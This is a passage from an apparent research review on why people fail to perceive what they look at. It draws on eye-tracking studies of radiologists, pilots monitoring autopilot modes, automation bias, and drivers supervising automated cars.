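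Guessing adds to the disagreement. Smith and colleagues' participants answered an average of 4.87 out of every six yes-or-no questions correctly, or 81%. If they guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 62% of the answers and guessed another 19% correctly. Almost a quarter of the correct answers would then have been lucky guesses, which no gaze measure could be expected to predict.

Noise in both measures weakens the correlation further:

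observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of gaze measure × reliability of probe)

If the true correlation between a gaze measure and a probe is 0.7, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.44. A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for a probe. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a study of nursing students in which one estimate of SAGAT's reliability ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. A low correlation between gaze and SAGAT is therefore weak evidence against either measure.

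To establish whether a supervisor perceived an item, researchers need a response that depends on it, such as a report of a fault that nothing else on the display would reveal. If the supervisor does not report the fault, the gaze record helps to explain why. A supervisor who never looked at it may need a better layout or a reminder to check, but one who looked straight at it needs a different remedy. A wrong answer on a freeze probe does not show whether the supervisor looked.

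## Looking without perceiving in laboratory tasks and radiology

People can look straight at something and fail to perceive it. The clearest evidence comes from laboratory tasks and radiology, where observers have to report an object or a change while an eye tracker records whether they looked at it. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue in *Normal blindness* that everyone makes these looked-but-failed-to-see errors, which are a by-product of how vision normally works.

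### The gorilla in the lung scan

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something clearly visible, and usually unexpected, while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, published by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, viewers watched two teams passing a ball and counted the white team's passes. During the game, a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the middle, pounded her chest and left. About half the viewers did not report the gorilla, even when the researchers asked about it in several ways.

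*The invisible gorilla strikes again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) tested experts by asking 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small round spots that can be an early sign of cancer. A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body, and the radiologist scrolls through it. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to five slices of the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, and people detected it easily in control tests. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not notice it, though the small sample makes the 95% confidence interval wide (about 64% to 93%).

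Twelve of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it, for an average of 547 milliseconds. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) gives a lower average of 329 milliseconds, which is about the average for all 20 if the other eight count as zero. The 20 spent an average of nearly six seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla, so most had time to see it. The four who noticed the gorilla presumably looked at it too, in which case 12 of the 16 radiologists who looked at it missed it.

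The experiment shows that experts can miss what they look at, but it doesn't measure how often they miss clinically important findings. A radiologist checking for pneumonia knows that a nodule might also be there, but has no reason to expect a gorilla. Little research uses more realistic findings. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five radiology papers on inattentional blindness, some of which used clinically important unexpected findings such as a large breast mass.

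A longer look does not guarantee perception either. Memmert (2006), in *The effects of eye movements, age, and expertise on inattentional blindness*, recorded where children looked during the basketball video. Those who missed the gorilla looked at it for about a second on average, as did those who noticed it.

In Memmert's second experiment, basketball experts noticed the gorilla more often than novices, perhaps because counting passes took less of their attention. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, however, fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a print, probably because they had learned to ignore irrelevant detail.

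### Changes missed at the point of gaze

Change blindness is the failure to notice that something in view has changed. A sudden change normally produces a flicker of motion that attracts attention, but a blink or a saccade can hide the flicker. O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues (2000), in *Picture Changes During Blinks*, showed ten students 48 photographs of everyday scenes. Each time a student blinked, the computer switched between the original photograph and a version in which something had moved, changed colour, appeared or disappeared. The changes covered about 5% of the picture on average. The students knew that each picture would change, and pressed a button when they noticed the change.

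Students missed more than 40% of the changes within one degree of where they were looking. Half the changes affected things that at least three of five judges had mentioned when describing the picture, and the rest affected things no judge had mentioned. Students noticed changes to the mentioned things much faster, partly because they looked at them more. But when they were looking directly at the change, it made no difference whether the judges had mentioned the item. O'Regan and colleagues suggest that a minor detail becomes the centre of interest while someone is looking at it.

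The 40% probably overstates how often people fail to perceive what is in front of them. To notice a change hidden by a blink, a student had to remember what was there before and compare it with what was there now. Someone could see a railing clearly without remembering that it had been lower. Whether this counts as a failure of perception-level awareness depends on whether the critical item is the current state or the change. A supervisor who reads the current mode on a display has perceived the mode, but may not know that it has just changed.

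Blinks alone could hide roughly 3% to 10% of sudden changes. O'Regan and colleagues put the normal rate at 20 to 30 blinks a minute, each lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds, so the eyes are shut for two to six seconds in every minute. If a marker stays beside a changed value, the viewer doesn't need to see the change happen.

### Search, recognition and decision errors

In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody divided the nodules that radiologists missed in chest X-rays into three groups by how long the radiologists had looked at them. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the time thresholds and the share of missed nodules in each group.

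| Error | Time spent looking within 2.8° of the nodule | Proposed explanation | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | None | The radiologist never looked at the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition | Less than 600 ms | The radiologist looked at the nodule but did not pick it out from the background | 25% |
| Decision | More than 600 ms | The radiologist noticed the nodule but wrongly judged it harmless | 45% |

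By this measure, the radiologists had looked at 70% of the nodules they missed. A more thorough search might prevent search errors, but decision errors call for better judgement about what a nodule looks like.

In *Detection or decision errors*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004) tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists as they viewed 45 chest X-rays containing 33 nodules. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds and for more than a second in 65% of cases. In the full test of seven radiologists and 81 nodules, missed nodules were not significantly less visible than detected ones on an index that combined size, contrast and sharpness of outline.

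Among the missed nodules that radiologists had looked at, decision errors made up 64% (45 / (25 + 45)) in the 1978 study and 65% in Manning and colleagues' study. This close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the dwell-time threshold for a decision error was 600 milliseconds in the first study and one second in the second.

The two studies differ on search errors, which made up 30% of misses in the first and none in the second. If Manning and colleagues' four radiologists missed nodules at the full group's 27% rate, they had about 36 misses. With a true share of 30%, about 11 of those would have been search errors, so chance cannot explain why there were none. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung nodules, also found that readers rarely missed a nodule without looking at it at all.

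Part of the disagreement may come from how close to the target a look has to be to count. At a viewing distance of 65 centimetres, 2.8 degrees covers about three centimetres. A larger circle would turn some search errors into recognition errors. Changing the time threshold also reclassifies errors. A miss after an 800-millisecond look is a decision error if the threshold is 600 milliseconds, but a recognition error if it is one second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the threshold at about half a second.

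According to that paper, researchers have traditionally thought the three errors were about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. Other studies show that how common each error is differs greatly between tasks. The third row of the table below covers abnormalities that readers missed when the image also contained another one, and is from a study by Kevin Berbaum and colleagues that Wu and Wolfe describe. The last three rows are from *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, a review of research on three-dimensional scans.

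| Task | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules in chest X-rays, 1978 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Nodules in chest X-rays, 2004 | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Additional abnormalities in chest X-rays | Very few | 35% | 58% |
| Abnormalities in a virtual tour of the colon | Almost none | Most | Not given |
| Masses in 3D breast images | Not given | Most | Not given |
| Tiny calcium deposits in 3D breast images | About half | About half | Not given |

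Decision errors also seem to be less common in chest CT than in ordinary X-rays. In an X-ray, ribs and blood vessels overlap the lungs, so a nodule can be hard to identify even after a long look. CT largely removes the overlap but gives the radiologist much more to search.

An experiment by Geoffrey Rubin and colleagues, which Diagnostic Imaging reported, shows how these two problems combine. On average, radiologists searched only 26.7% of the lung in about three and a quarter minutes. Almost all the nodules they detected (990 of 992) were within 50 pixels of a point they had looked at. But they also missed nodules that were this close to their gaze. The miss rate for these nodules ranged from 17% for the most successful radiologist, who detected 103 of 124, to 53% for the least successful, who detected 47 of 100.

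Dwell time alone cannot prove that a miss was a "decision error." The 12 radiologists who looked at the gorilla did so for an average of 547 milliseconds, so some probably passed the 600-millisecond threshold. But it is hard to believe that any of them considered the gorilla and judged it to be normal lung, which is why Wu and Wolfe classify most of these misses as recognition errors. Memmert's children looked at the gorilla for about a second, but they may have been following the ball or a player in front of it. To tell a wrong decision from a failure to notice, researchers would need to ask people what they saw at that spot, preferably while it is still in view.

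### Why people miss what they look at

Wolfe and colleagues explain many of these errors with a single model. People can identify objects only in a region around the point of gaze, and they do not have time to identify everything in it. In one example, the region contains about 17 letters. At a plausible rate of 20 letters a second, a person can identify four or five during a typical fixation of 200 to 250 milliseconds. Even at 40 to 50 a second, about the highest rate researchers propose, they would identify only 8 to 12, though an eye tracker might record that they had looked at all 17.

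What people are looking for influences which objects they attend to. Someone searching for a red T will pay little attention to black letters. Viewers of the basketball video were more likely to notice the black gorilla if they were counting passes by the team in black. Looking for small, white, round nodules may have steered the radiologists' attention away from a large, dark gorilla.

People can also select an object and give up on it too soon. In the model, evidence about an object builds up until it is enough to identify the object. If this takes too long, attention moves on. Wolfe and colleagues base this on an experiment in which people searched for three specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for anything in three categories, such as fruit. Recognising a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognising the particular shoe. When the specific objects were much more common than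 the category targets, people missed the category targets at seven times the rate of the specific objects.

Wolfe and colleagues see no reason to think that people selected the category targets less often. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Wu and Wolfe noted in 2019 that nobody had yet used eye tracking to check whether people look at the targets they miss in this kind of task.

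People miss rare targets more easily because they demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical model of such judgements, shows how large the effect of demanding more evidence can be. Suppose every object has a score for how suspicious it looks. Scores average 0 for harmless objects and 2 for targets, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a fraction p of the objects are targets, the observer makes the fewest errors by reporting objects that score above 1 + ln[(1 − p) / p] / 2.

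| Share of objects that are targets | Score needed to report | Targets missed | Harmless objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 83% | 0.2% |

The observer is equally good at telling targets from harmless objects in all three rows, but misses five times as many targets in the last row as in the first because reporting more would cause too many false alarms. People for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm should set a lower threshold than this. Research on vigilance, meaning prolonged monitoring for rare signals, suggests a similar explanation. More recent work suggests that people become less willing to report the signals, rather than less able to detect them as researchers used to think.

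Mind wandering is another possible cause, but it is not one of the main factors in the model. Wolfe and colleagues leave open how much errors depend on mental states such as fatigue.

People may also perceive something and forget it before anyone asks. This could explain some of the gorilla results, because the questions came after the video or scan had ended. Forgetting is less likely to explain missed nodules, because radiologists could report nodules while still viewing the image.

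In *Six ways of failing to see*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) respond to Wolfe and colleagues by distinguishing six kinds of failure and arguing that the differences matter. They matter for prevention because telling people to look more carefully will do little if they looked carefully and then forgot.

Gaze data can distinguish only some of these causes, and researchers often need to change the task or ask questions to identify the rest.

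| Possible cause of a miss | What the gaze record might show | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to something else in the same place | A look of any length | Move the two things apart |
| Looking for too narrow a target | No look, or a look of any length | Tell people to look for other things too |
| Giving up on an item too soon | Usually a short look | Make slow-to-recognise targets more common |
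| Rare targets | A look of any length, or a search that ends early | Add more targets |
| Mind wandering | A look of any length | Interrupt people and ask what they are thinking about |
| Forgetting | A look of any length | Ask for an immediate response |

### Perceiving without looking

People can also perceive some things without looking directly at them, through peripheral vision. Students in O'Regan and colleagues' study detected about 10% of the changes that happened 2 to 10 degrees from their point of gaze, compared with almost 60% of those within one degree. Sharper vision at the centre may explain only part of the difference. Attention and gaze usually move together, so the students may have noticed a change because they were attending to it, and were also looking there.

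Radiologists can learn a lot from a single glance. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to look around. The radiologists classified about 70% correctly, compared with nearly all when they had unlimited time. In a later experiment with 300-millisecond exposures, detection fell by half when a nodule was five degrees from the point of gaze.

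Karla Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between 250 milliseconds and two seconds. The radiologists could tell normal from abnormal cases better than chance, but could not say where the abnormality was. They did better than chance even when the image showed only the patient's other breast, which had no visible tumour. They were apparently responding to the overall texture of the tissue. An analysis based on areas of interest cannot capture this kind of perception, because the relevant information is not in any one area.

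Peripheral vision also makes it hard to calculate how much of an image someone has searched. Kundel and colleagues found that a circle with a radius of 3.5 degrees around the point of gaze was the most effective size for finding nodules. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, a study of interruptions during CT reading, used a circle 2.5 degrees in diameter, partly because it was unclear whether the usual estimates applied to CT. The larger circle has almost eight times the area. Wu and Wolfe therefore trust comparisons, such as whether someone searched more of an image under one condition than another, more than absolute percentages. They also point out that experts don't need to look everywhere, because they learn where abnormalities are unlikely to be.

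### Showing readers their own gaze

People have a poor memory for where they have looked. Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016) showed people a scene for three seconds and sometimes asked them to click on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Participants did this no better than they guessed where someone else would have looked. A gaze record could therefore give people information they do not already have.

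In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski had radiology residents examine chest X-rays for nodules and then view the same images again. On the second viewing, circles marked the places where the residents had looked for more than a second. Their performance improved by 16%, and they found more nodules without reporting more false ones. A second viewing without circles brought no improvement.

Manning and colleagues' results may explain why the circles helped. Their radiologists looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed, but at only about 20% of the areas they correctly judged to be clear. Long looks were thus about 3.25 times as common at missed nodules. If 5% of the places a radiologist leaves unmarked contain a nodule, about 15% of those that got a long look would contain one, compared with about 2% of those that got a shorter look. Most circles would still mark harmless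 tissue, but they would direct the second look to the places most likely to contain a missed nodule.

Later experiments with a different kind of feedback were less successful. In *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, Drew and Williams (2017) showed people, as they searched, which areas they had already covered. Across six experiments, this did not reliably improve accuracy or speed. Peltier and Becker (2017) also found no improvement when they showed people which areas they had not yet inspected.

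These findings do not necessarily contradict the 1990 result. Feedback about unsearched areas can prevent only search errors, which made up 30% of misses in the 1978 study and none in Manning and colleagues' study. Even then, the person has to recognise the target once they look at it. The circles instead drew attention to places that people had examined and passed over. The timing also differed, and feedback during a search may be distracting. An experiment that gave both kinds of feedback to the same people, at the same stage, could show which difference matters.

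Circles would be less useful for something as unexpected as the gorilla. The radiologists who failed to notice the gorilla despite looking at it did so for about half a second on average, so a one-second threshold would probably have left it unmarked for most of them. A lower threshold would also have marked more harmless places.

Wolfe and colleagues suggest using a second reader, because what one person misses may be obvious to another. If two radiologists each miss 27% of nodules and their misses are independent, both will miss only about 7%. If each has an 83% chance of missing a gorilla, both will miss it 69% of the time, even if their misses are independent, which they probably are not because both radiologists are looking for nodules. To catch unexpected problems, it may be better to give the second reader a different search task.

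## Looking without perceiving when supervising automation

Supervising automation differs from reading a scan because the machine does most of the work and usually does it correctly. The supervisor looks at the same displays again and again, nearly always sees what they expected, and has to notice the rare occasion when something is wrong. They can miss it in three ways:

1. Not looking. Their eyes do not reach the critical item in time.
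2. Looking without registering. Their eyes reach the item, but they do not take in what it shows.
3. Registering without grasping the meaning. They take in what it shows, but do not realise what it implies or that they need to act.

An operator who doesn't look at information, or looks without registering it, has failed to perceive it, while one who registers it without grasping its meaning has failed to comprehend it. An eye tracker can detect only the failure to look, because the other two failures can leave identical gaze records.

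### Pilots and the mode display

In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published the best-known study of how pilots watch an autopilot. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a full simulator for about an hour. Two later reviews, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) and *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary), give the details.

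The mode display is a line of short labels at the top of the pilot's main screen. It shows what the autopilot and autothrottle are doing, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed descent. Pilots looked at it only 2.5% of the time, in glances that averaged 0.40 seconds, which implies about one glance every 16 seconds. Glances at the other instruments on the same screen averaged 0.60 seconds.

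Pilots often failed to look after the mode changed, even though a green box surrounds a new mode for ten seconds.

| Type of mode change | No look within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the new mode | 34% |
| The automation changed mode, as the pilot probably expected | 31% |
| The automation changed mode, and the pilot probably did not expect it | 40% |

These figures are close to what we would expect if the changes had not attracted the pilots' eyes. If glances came at random, once every 16 seconds on average, the chance of none in a given 20 seconds would be e^(−20/16), or 29%. The true chance would be somewhat higher, because some pilots looked less often than others.

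A NASA simulator study with ten airline crews supports this interpretation. In *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, Dill and Young compared the five seconds before and after each mode change with the rest of the flight. Pilots looked at the mode display slightly less often around a change. They checked it frequently overall, about once every 4 seconds for the pilot monitoring and every 9.5 seconds for the pilot flying. But a pilot who sees a new mode on a routine check has to remember the old one to know that it has changed.

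Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens also tested what happened when pilots did look. Three times in each flight, they made the display show a mode that was wrong for that phase and left it there for several minutes. The eye tracker recorded a look at the wrong mode in 31 of the 60 cases, but a pilot pointed out the error only once.

Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots either did not notice the false label or did not understand the modes well enough to know it was wrong. The experiment also gave them little reason to question the label, because it had no effect on the aircraft. A pilot who checked the speed and altitude would have found both behaving normally. Some pilots may have noticed the label, seen that the aircraft was doing the right thing and said nothing, so the result does not show that pilots fail to perceive 97% of what they look at.

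Another part of the flight tested a mode that did affect the aircraft. When pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the automation switched to a mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft does not begin its descent automatically. Pilots had to change the mode to VNAV PTH to descend on schedule, but only four of the 20 did so in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the VNAV ALT label but done nothing. The remaining seven either did not look or had gaps in their gaze data.

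According to Mumaw and Billman, many pilots who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it had happened. They may have missed the letters "ALT", or read them without knowing what they meant for the descent. The researchers also asked the pilots how each VNAV mode works, and concluded that gaps in the pilots' understanding were part of the problem. For these pilots, a reminder to look at the mode display would not have been enough.

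In a smaller experiment from 2001, which Sarter describes, Diez and colleagues combined eye tracking with freeze probes. They interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots six times during simulated flights and asked them to recall what their instruments showed. The pilots remembered speed, altitude and position well. They often knew that some automatic mode was on, but not which one. Their fixations tended to be 200 to 300 milliseconds longer on the items they recalled correctly. Longer looks may have helped them take in the information, or the pilots may have looked longer at what they already considered important.

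The pilots' neglect of the mode display was not necessarily careless, since Sarter found across several studies that pilots preferred to monitor the aircraft's behavior rather than its mode indications. This works when a mode has an immediate effect, because the speed or altitude soon changes, but not for a mode like VNAV ALT, whose effect appears only later, when the aircraft should start to descend and doesn't.

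### Two pilots on the same flight deck

An airliner has two pilots, so one can notice what the other misses. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring checks the flight path and handles other tasks. Many airlines also require pilots to check each mode change on the display and call it out.

In 2006, Björklund and colleagues tested how well this works with six crews in a Boeing 737 simulator. Each crew flew from Amsterdam to London twice, swapping roles. The researchers had gaze data for 418 of the 521 mode changes. Pilots looked at the display within 10 seconds of 47% of these changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They did not look within 20 seconds of the remaining 40%, much the same as in the 747 study. The pilot flying checked 56% of changes and the other pilot 65%.

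If the two pilots had looked independently of each other, both would have missed about 15% of changes (0.44 × 0.35). The real figure could be much higher, because the same things tend to distract both pilots. A radio call, for instance, may draw both pilots' eyes away from the mode display.

The call-outs were even less reliable as a check. Mumaw and colleagues report that the crews made only 146 call-outs, and that in 114 of them the pilot named the new mode before looking at it. A pilot who has just pressed a button knows which mode should appear and can name it from memory, so the call-out might be the same even if the button press failed. The other pilot learns from it what the first one intended, but not what the automation did.

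*Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) examined how two pilots divide their attention. Seventeen crews from two British airlines flew approaches to Heathrow in a 737 simulator, with both pilots wearing eye-tracking glasses. Each crew flew with and without the autopilot, and each pilot took both roles, flying and monitoring. Jarvis measured how long the pilots looked at the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft's nose and wings are level, and at the main navigation display. The table shows the average viewing times, in seconds, over a 375-second period.

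| | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring | Both pilots added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, flying by hand | 213 | 58 | 271 |
| Attitude, autopilot on | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| Navigation, flying by hand | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Navigation, autopilot on | 52 | 50 | 103 |

With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked at the attitude display far less and the navigation display far more. The pilot monitoring's attention shifted in the same direction, although ideally that pilot would have compensated by watching the attitude display more closely. Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring and suggests that it may explain some accidents that investigators have blamed on inadequate monitoring, since both pilots may have been monitoring actively but looking in the same place.

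Adding up the pilots' times does not show whether they looked at the same moment, but the timing makes little difference to total coverage here. With the autopilot on, the attitude display would have gone unwatched 77% of the time if the pilots had taken turns perfectly and 78% if they had looked independently. Better turn-taking could still have shortened the longest gaps.

Jarvis did not introduce any failures, so his results cannot show that parallel monitoring makes crews miss more. But they cast doubt on official British advice that pilots should monitor the instruments with the autopilot on just as they would when flying by hand. Jarvis argues that pilots learn from experience that the attitude display rarely shows anything unexpected when the autopilot is flying, which lowers the display's expectancy and value in the SEEV model. Following the advice would therefore take constant effort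 that few people could sustain.

### Aircraft that crews did not mention

In the NASA study, Dill and Young also examined whether crews noticed other aircraft getting too close. The ten crews flew more than 230 simulated approaches to Memphis. In 27 approaches, another aircraft moved into the crew's path, and its symbol appeared on the navigation display without an alert. In 13 of the 27, neither pilot mentioned the conflict while it was developing, which Dill and Young call apparent inattentional blindness. In seven of these 13, the crew had to deal with the conflict below 450 feet, and in the other six, they never mentioned it.

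Their flight-by-flight list differs slightly from this summary. In 12 of its 28 flights, the crew either mentioned the other aircraft only after seeing it on the runway or never mentioned it.

| What the other aircraft did | Flights | Crew mentioned it during the approach | Crew mentioned it only on the runway, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted slowly towards the crew's runway | 11 | 6 | 5 |
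| Converged early in the approach | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Abandoned its landing and turned across the crew's path | 7 | 1 | 6 |

During a conflict, at least one pilot was looking at the navigation display for about 27% of the 30-second period that Dill and Young analysed, or about eight seconds. The average look lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds, which they consider long enough to spot the problem. Neither pilot looked at the display noticeably more during a conflict than during the rest of the flight.

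This result does not establish that pilots looked at the converging aircraft without perceiving it, because the area of interest was the whole navigation display, which also shows the route and other traffic. A pilot could have looked at the display for four seconds without looking at the aircraft. Ruling this out would have required an area of interest around the aircraft's moving symbol and a tracker accurate enough to distinguish looks at that symbol from looks at its neighbours.

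Also, a crew that said nothing about a conflict may still have seen it. The list shows no comment from the crew of one flight but notes that they judged it safe to land, which suggests that they had seen the other aircraft. Dill and Young acknowledge that crews may have taken some conflicts for a normal part of the simulation. This might help explain why nearly every crew mentioned one kind of conflict and hardly any mentioned another. Crews may also have assumed that a serious conflict would set off an alarm, as many other hazards on a modern flight deck do.

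### A slow loss of speed

The problem is clearer for a single instrument. *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*, by Dill, Young and colleagues, describes eleven crews who flew a different set of scenarios in the same simulator. In one, the autothrottle disconnected while the aircraft was circling in a holding pattern at about 230 knots. The screens showed the disconnection, but the researchers had turned off the warning tone. The aircraft stayed on course and gradually slowed until someone intervened.

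The paper gives figures for five of these flights, counting only looks of more than a second at the speed. The last column is the duration divided by the number of looks.

| Time until the speed stopped falling | Speed lost | Looks by both pilots | Average time per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 s | 9 knots | 5 | 4.4 s |
| 50 s | 22 knots | 8 | 6.3 s |
| 79 s | 25 knots | 11 | 7.2 s |
| 108 s | 40 knots | 11 | 9.8 s |
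| 118 s | 84 knots | 16 | 7.4 s |

In the worst case, the pilots looked at the speed 16 times while it fell by 84 knots. The pilot monitoring eventually said "watch your airspeed", and the control column briefly shook to warn of a stall.

Dill and colleagues conclude that looking more often did not necessarily lead to faster recognition. But in these five flights, the crew that looked most often recovered first, and the two crews that took longest to recover were among the three that looked least often. This is weak evidence, partly because the episode ends soon after someone looks and notices, which raises the rate of looking in short episodes.

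Frequent looks may even have made the fall in speed harder to notice. The speed dropped by about 0.7 knots a second and the pilot monitoring looked seven times in 118 seconds, so each reading would have been only about 12 knots lower than the last. A pilot could read every value correctly and still not realise that the speed was falling, unless they compared the readings with the target speed.

This also exposes a weakness in awareness deviation, which measures how much a value has changed since the operator last looked. With Schwerd and Schulte's setting for speed, a change of 12 knots gives a deviation of 1 − exp(−12/30), or 0.33, well below their alert limit of 0.6. The deviation returns to zero at every look, so their system might have given no alert while the aircraft lost 84 knots. To catch a slow drift, the system also has to compare the current value with its target.

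In another scenario, a faulty height sensor made the automation behave as though the aircraft were about to land. A similar fault contributed to the crash of a Turkish Airlines 737 near Amsterdam in 2009. The engines went to idle, and the mode display showed the change. Eight of the 11 pilots flying looked at that display within five seconds, but several crews took 30 to 60 seconds to disconnect the automation. Some asked "what just happened?" or "why is it doing that?" They had noticed that something was wrong but had not connected it with the modes on the screen. None of the 22 pilots had experienced this failure before.

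### Following wrong advice after checking it

Some automated systems also tell the supervisor what is wrong and what to do about it. A supervisor who already knows the system's answer when checking it may interpret the evidence in its favour. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such advice instead of weighing the evidence. It can cause omission errors, in which supervisors miss a problem because the system did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation.

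In two experiments, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*) had people supervise a simulated process with the help of an automated aid. The researchers recorded which readings people opened, rather than their eye movements. Some people followed the aid's wrong diagnosis even though they had opened all the readings they needed to reject it.

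The researchers identified three ways to make such an error. People may check too few readings, see the contradictory evidence but discount it, or look at the evidence without really processing it. Someone who discounts the evidence understands that the readings and the diagnosis disagree, but decides that the aid is more likely to be right. If the aid has been right hundreds of times before, this judgement can be reasonable even though it is wrong.

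Experiencing failures can make people more careful, but the effect may be limited to the part of the system they have seen fail. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure. Failures had a stronger effect than a long run of correct advice. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms later checked more carefully for unreported faults and made fewer omission errors. But they were no more careful in checking the aid's diagnoses, and they followed wrong ones just as often.

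Radiologists who read with AI face a similar choice about where to look. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with breast cancer. Their average accuracy rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With AI, they looked longer at areas with cancer and covered less of the rest of the breast.

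This way of searching is efficient when the AI is right. When the AI misses a cancer, a radiologist who covers less of the image is less likely to look where the cancer is. When it marks harmless tissue, a long look at the mark does not show whether the radiologist is questioning the AI or looking for reasons to agree with it. Overall accuracy can improve even if radiologists become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, as long as those mistakes are rare. To measure oversight of the AI, researchers therefore need to report results separately for the cases in which it was wrong.

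### Drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle

The strongest evidence that looking is not enough comes from driving. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues describe three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The car steered and controlled its speed very reliably, but the driver had to supervise it and step in if necessary. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not respond, so the driver had to brake or steer.

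The researchers had told drivers about the system's limitations and their responsibility to supervise it, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the car or bag. A driver-monitoring system that checked only eyes and hands would have rated them as attentive until impact.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which drivers saw the object but expected the car to handle it, as it had handled everything else for half an hour. For a stationary car directly ahead, this explanation is more plausible than inattentional blindness, although gaze data alone cannot rule out that some drivers never noticed the car. Crashes into a garbage bag are harder to interpret, because a driver might see the bag clearly and decide that it is safe to hit.

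Later test-track experiments support the explanation. No drivers crashed when a more highly automated system issued a takeover request before the same event. The request directed the driver's eyes to the road and made it clear that the driver had to act.

*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the drivers and found that some patterns of behaviour before the obstacle appeared were associated with crashing. Gaze and other earlier behaviour might therefore help to identify a driver who has stopped supervising properly, even if a look at the obstacle cannot show that the driver is about to respond. The researchers developed the prediction method on drivers who all faced the same kind of event, so it may be less accurate on ordinary roads.

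### What to measure besides gaze

Mumaw and Billman argue that trainers and researchers should not use eye tracking as their only measure of a pilot's awareness. They point to distraction, mind wandering and the effect of expectations on what pilots see. Before the Spanair 5022 accident, a visual check of the flaps did not reveal that they were in the wrong position for take-off. In a summary of the paper, they add that pilots usually have a strong expectation of what an instrument will show before they look at it. This makes routine checks quick, but it may make a wrong value easier to miss.

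Researchers disagree about how attention fails over time. Mumaw and Billman cite laboratory research in which performance declined after as little as 15 minutes of continuous monitoring. But in *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler observed airline pilots whose monitoring did not get worse over long periods. The pilots missed things mainly when other tasks interrupted them. When nothing interrupted them, their minds often wandered, usually when this would do little harm. If no such time came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things. Supervisors' lapses may therefore depend less on the length of the shift than on what else is happening.

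Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze data with six other kinds of evidence. Each has its own weaknesses, and the studies of pilots illustrate some of them.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | The pilot changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH before the descent | A pilot who notices a problem may choose not to act, or may not know what to do |
| The aircraft's performance | The aircraft reaches a waypoint at the required height and speed | The automation or the other pilot may have produced the result |
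| What the pilot says | The pilot calls out the new mode | The pilot may be saying what they expect without having looked |
| Questions during the task | The evaluator briefly hides a display and asks what it showed | Pilots may watch more closely because they expect questions |
| Questions afterwards | The evaluator asks when the pilot first noticed the fault | The pilot may have forgotten, or may have worked it out later |
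| Tests of knowledge | The evaluator asks what VNAV ALT does | The pilot may know the answer but not have thought of it in flight |

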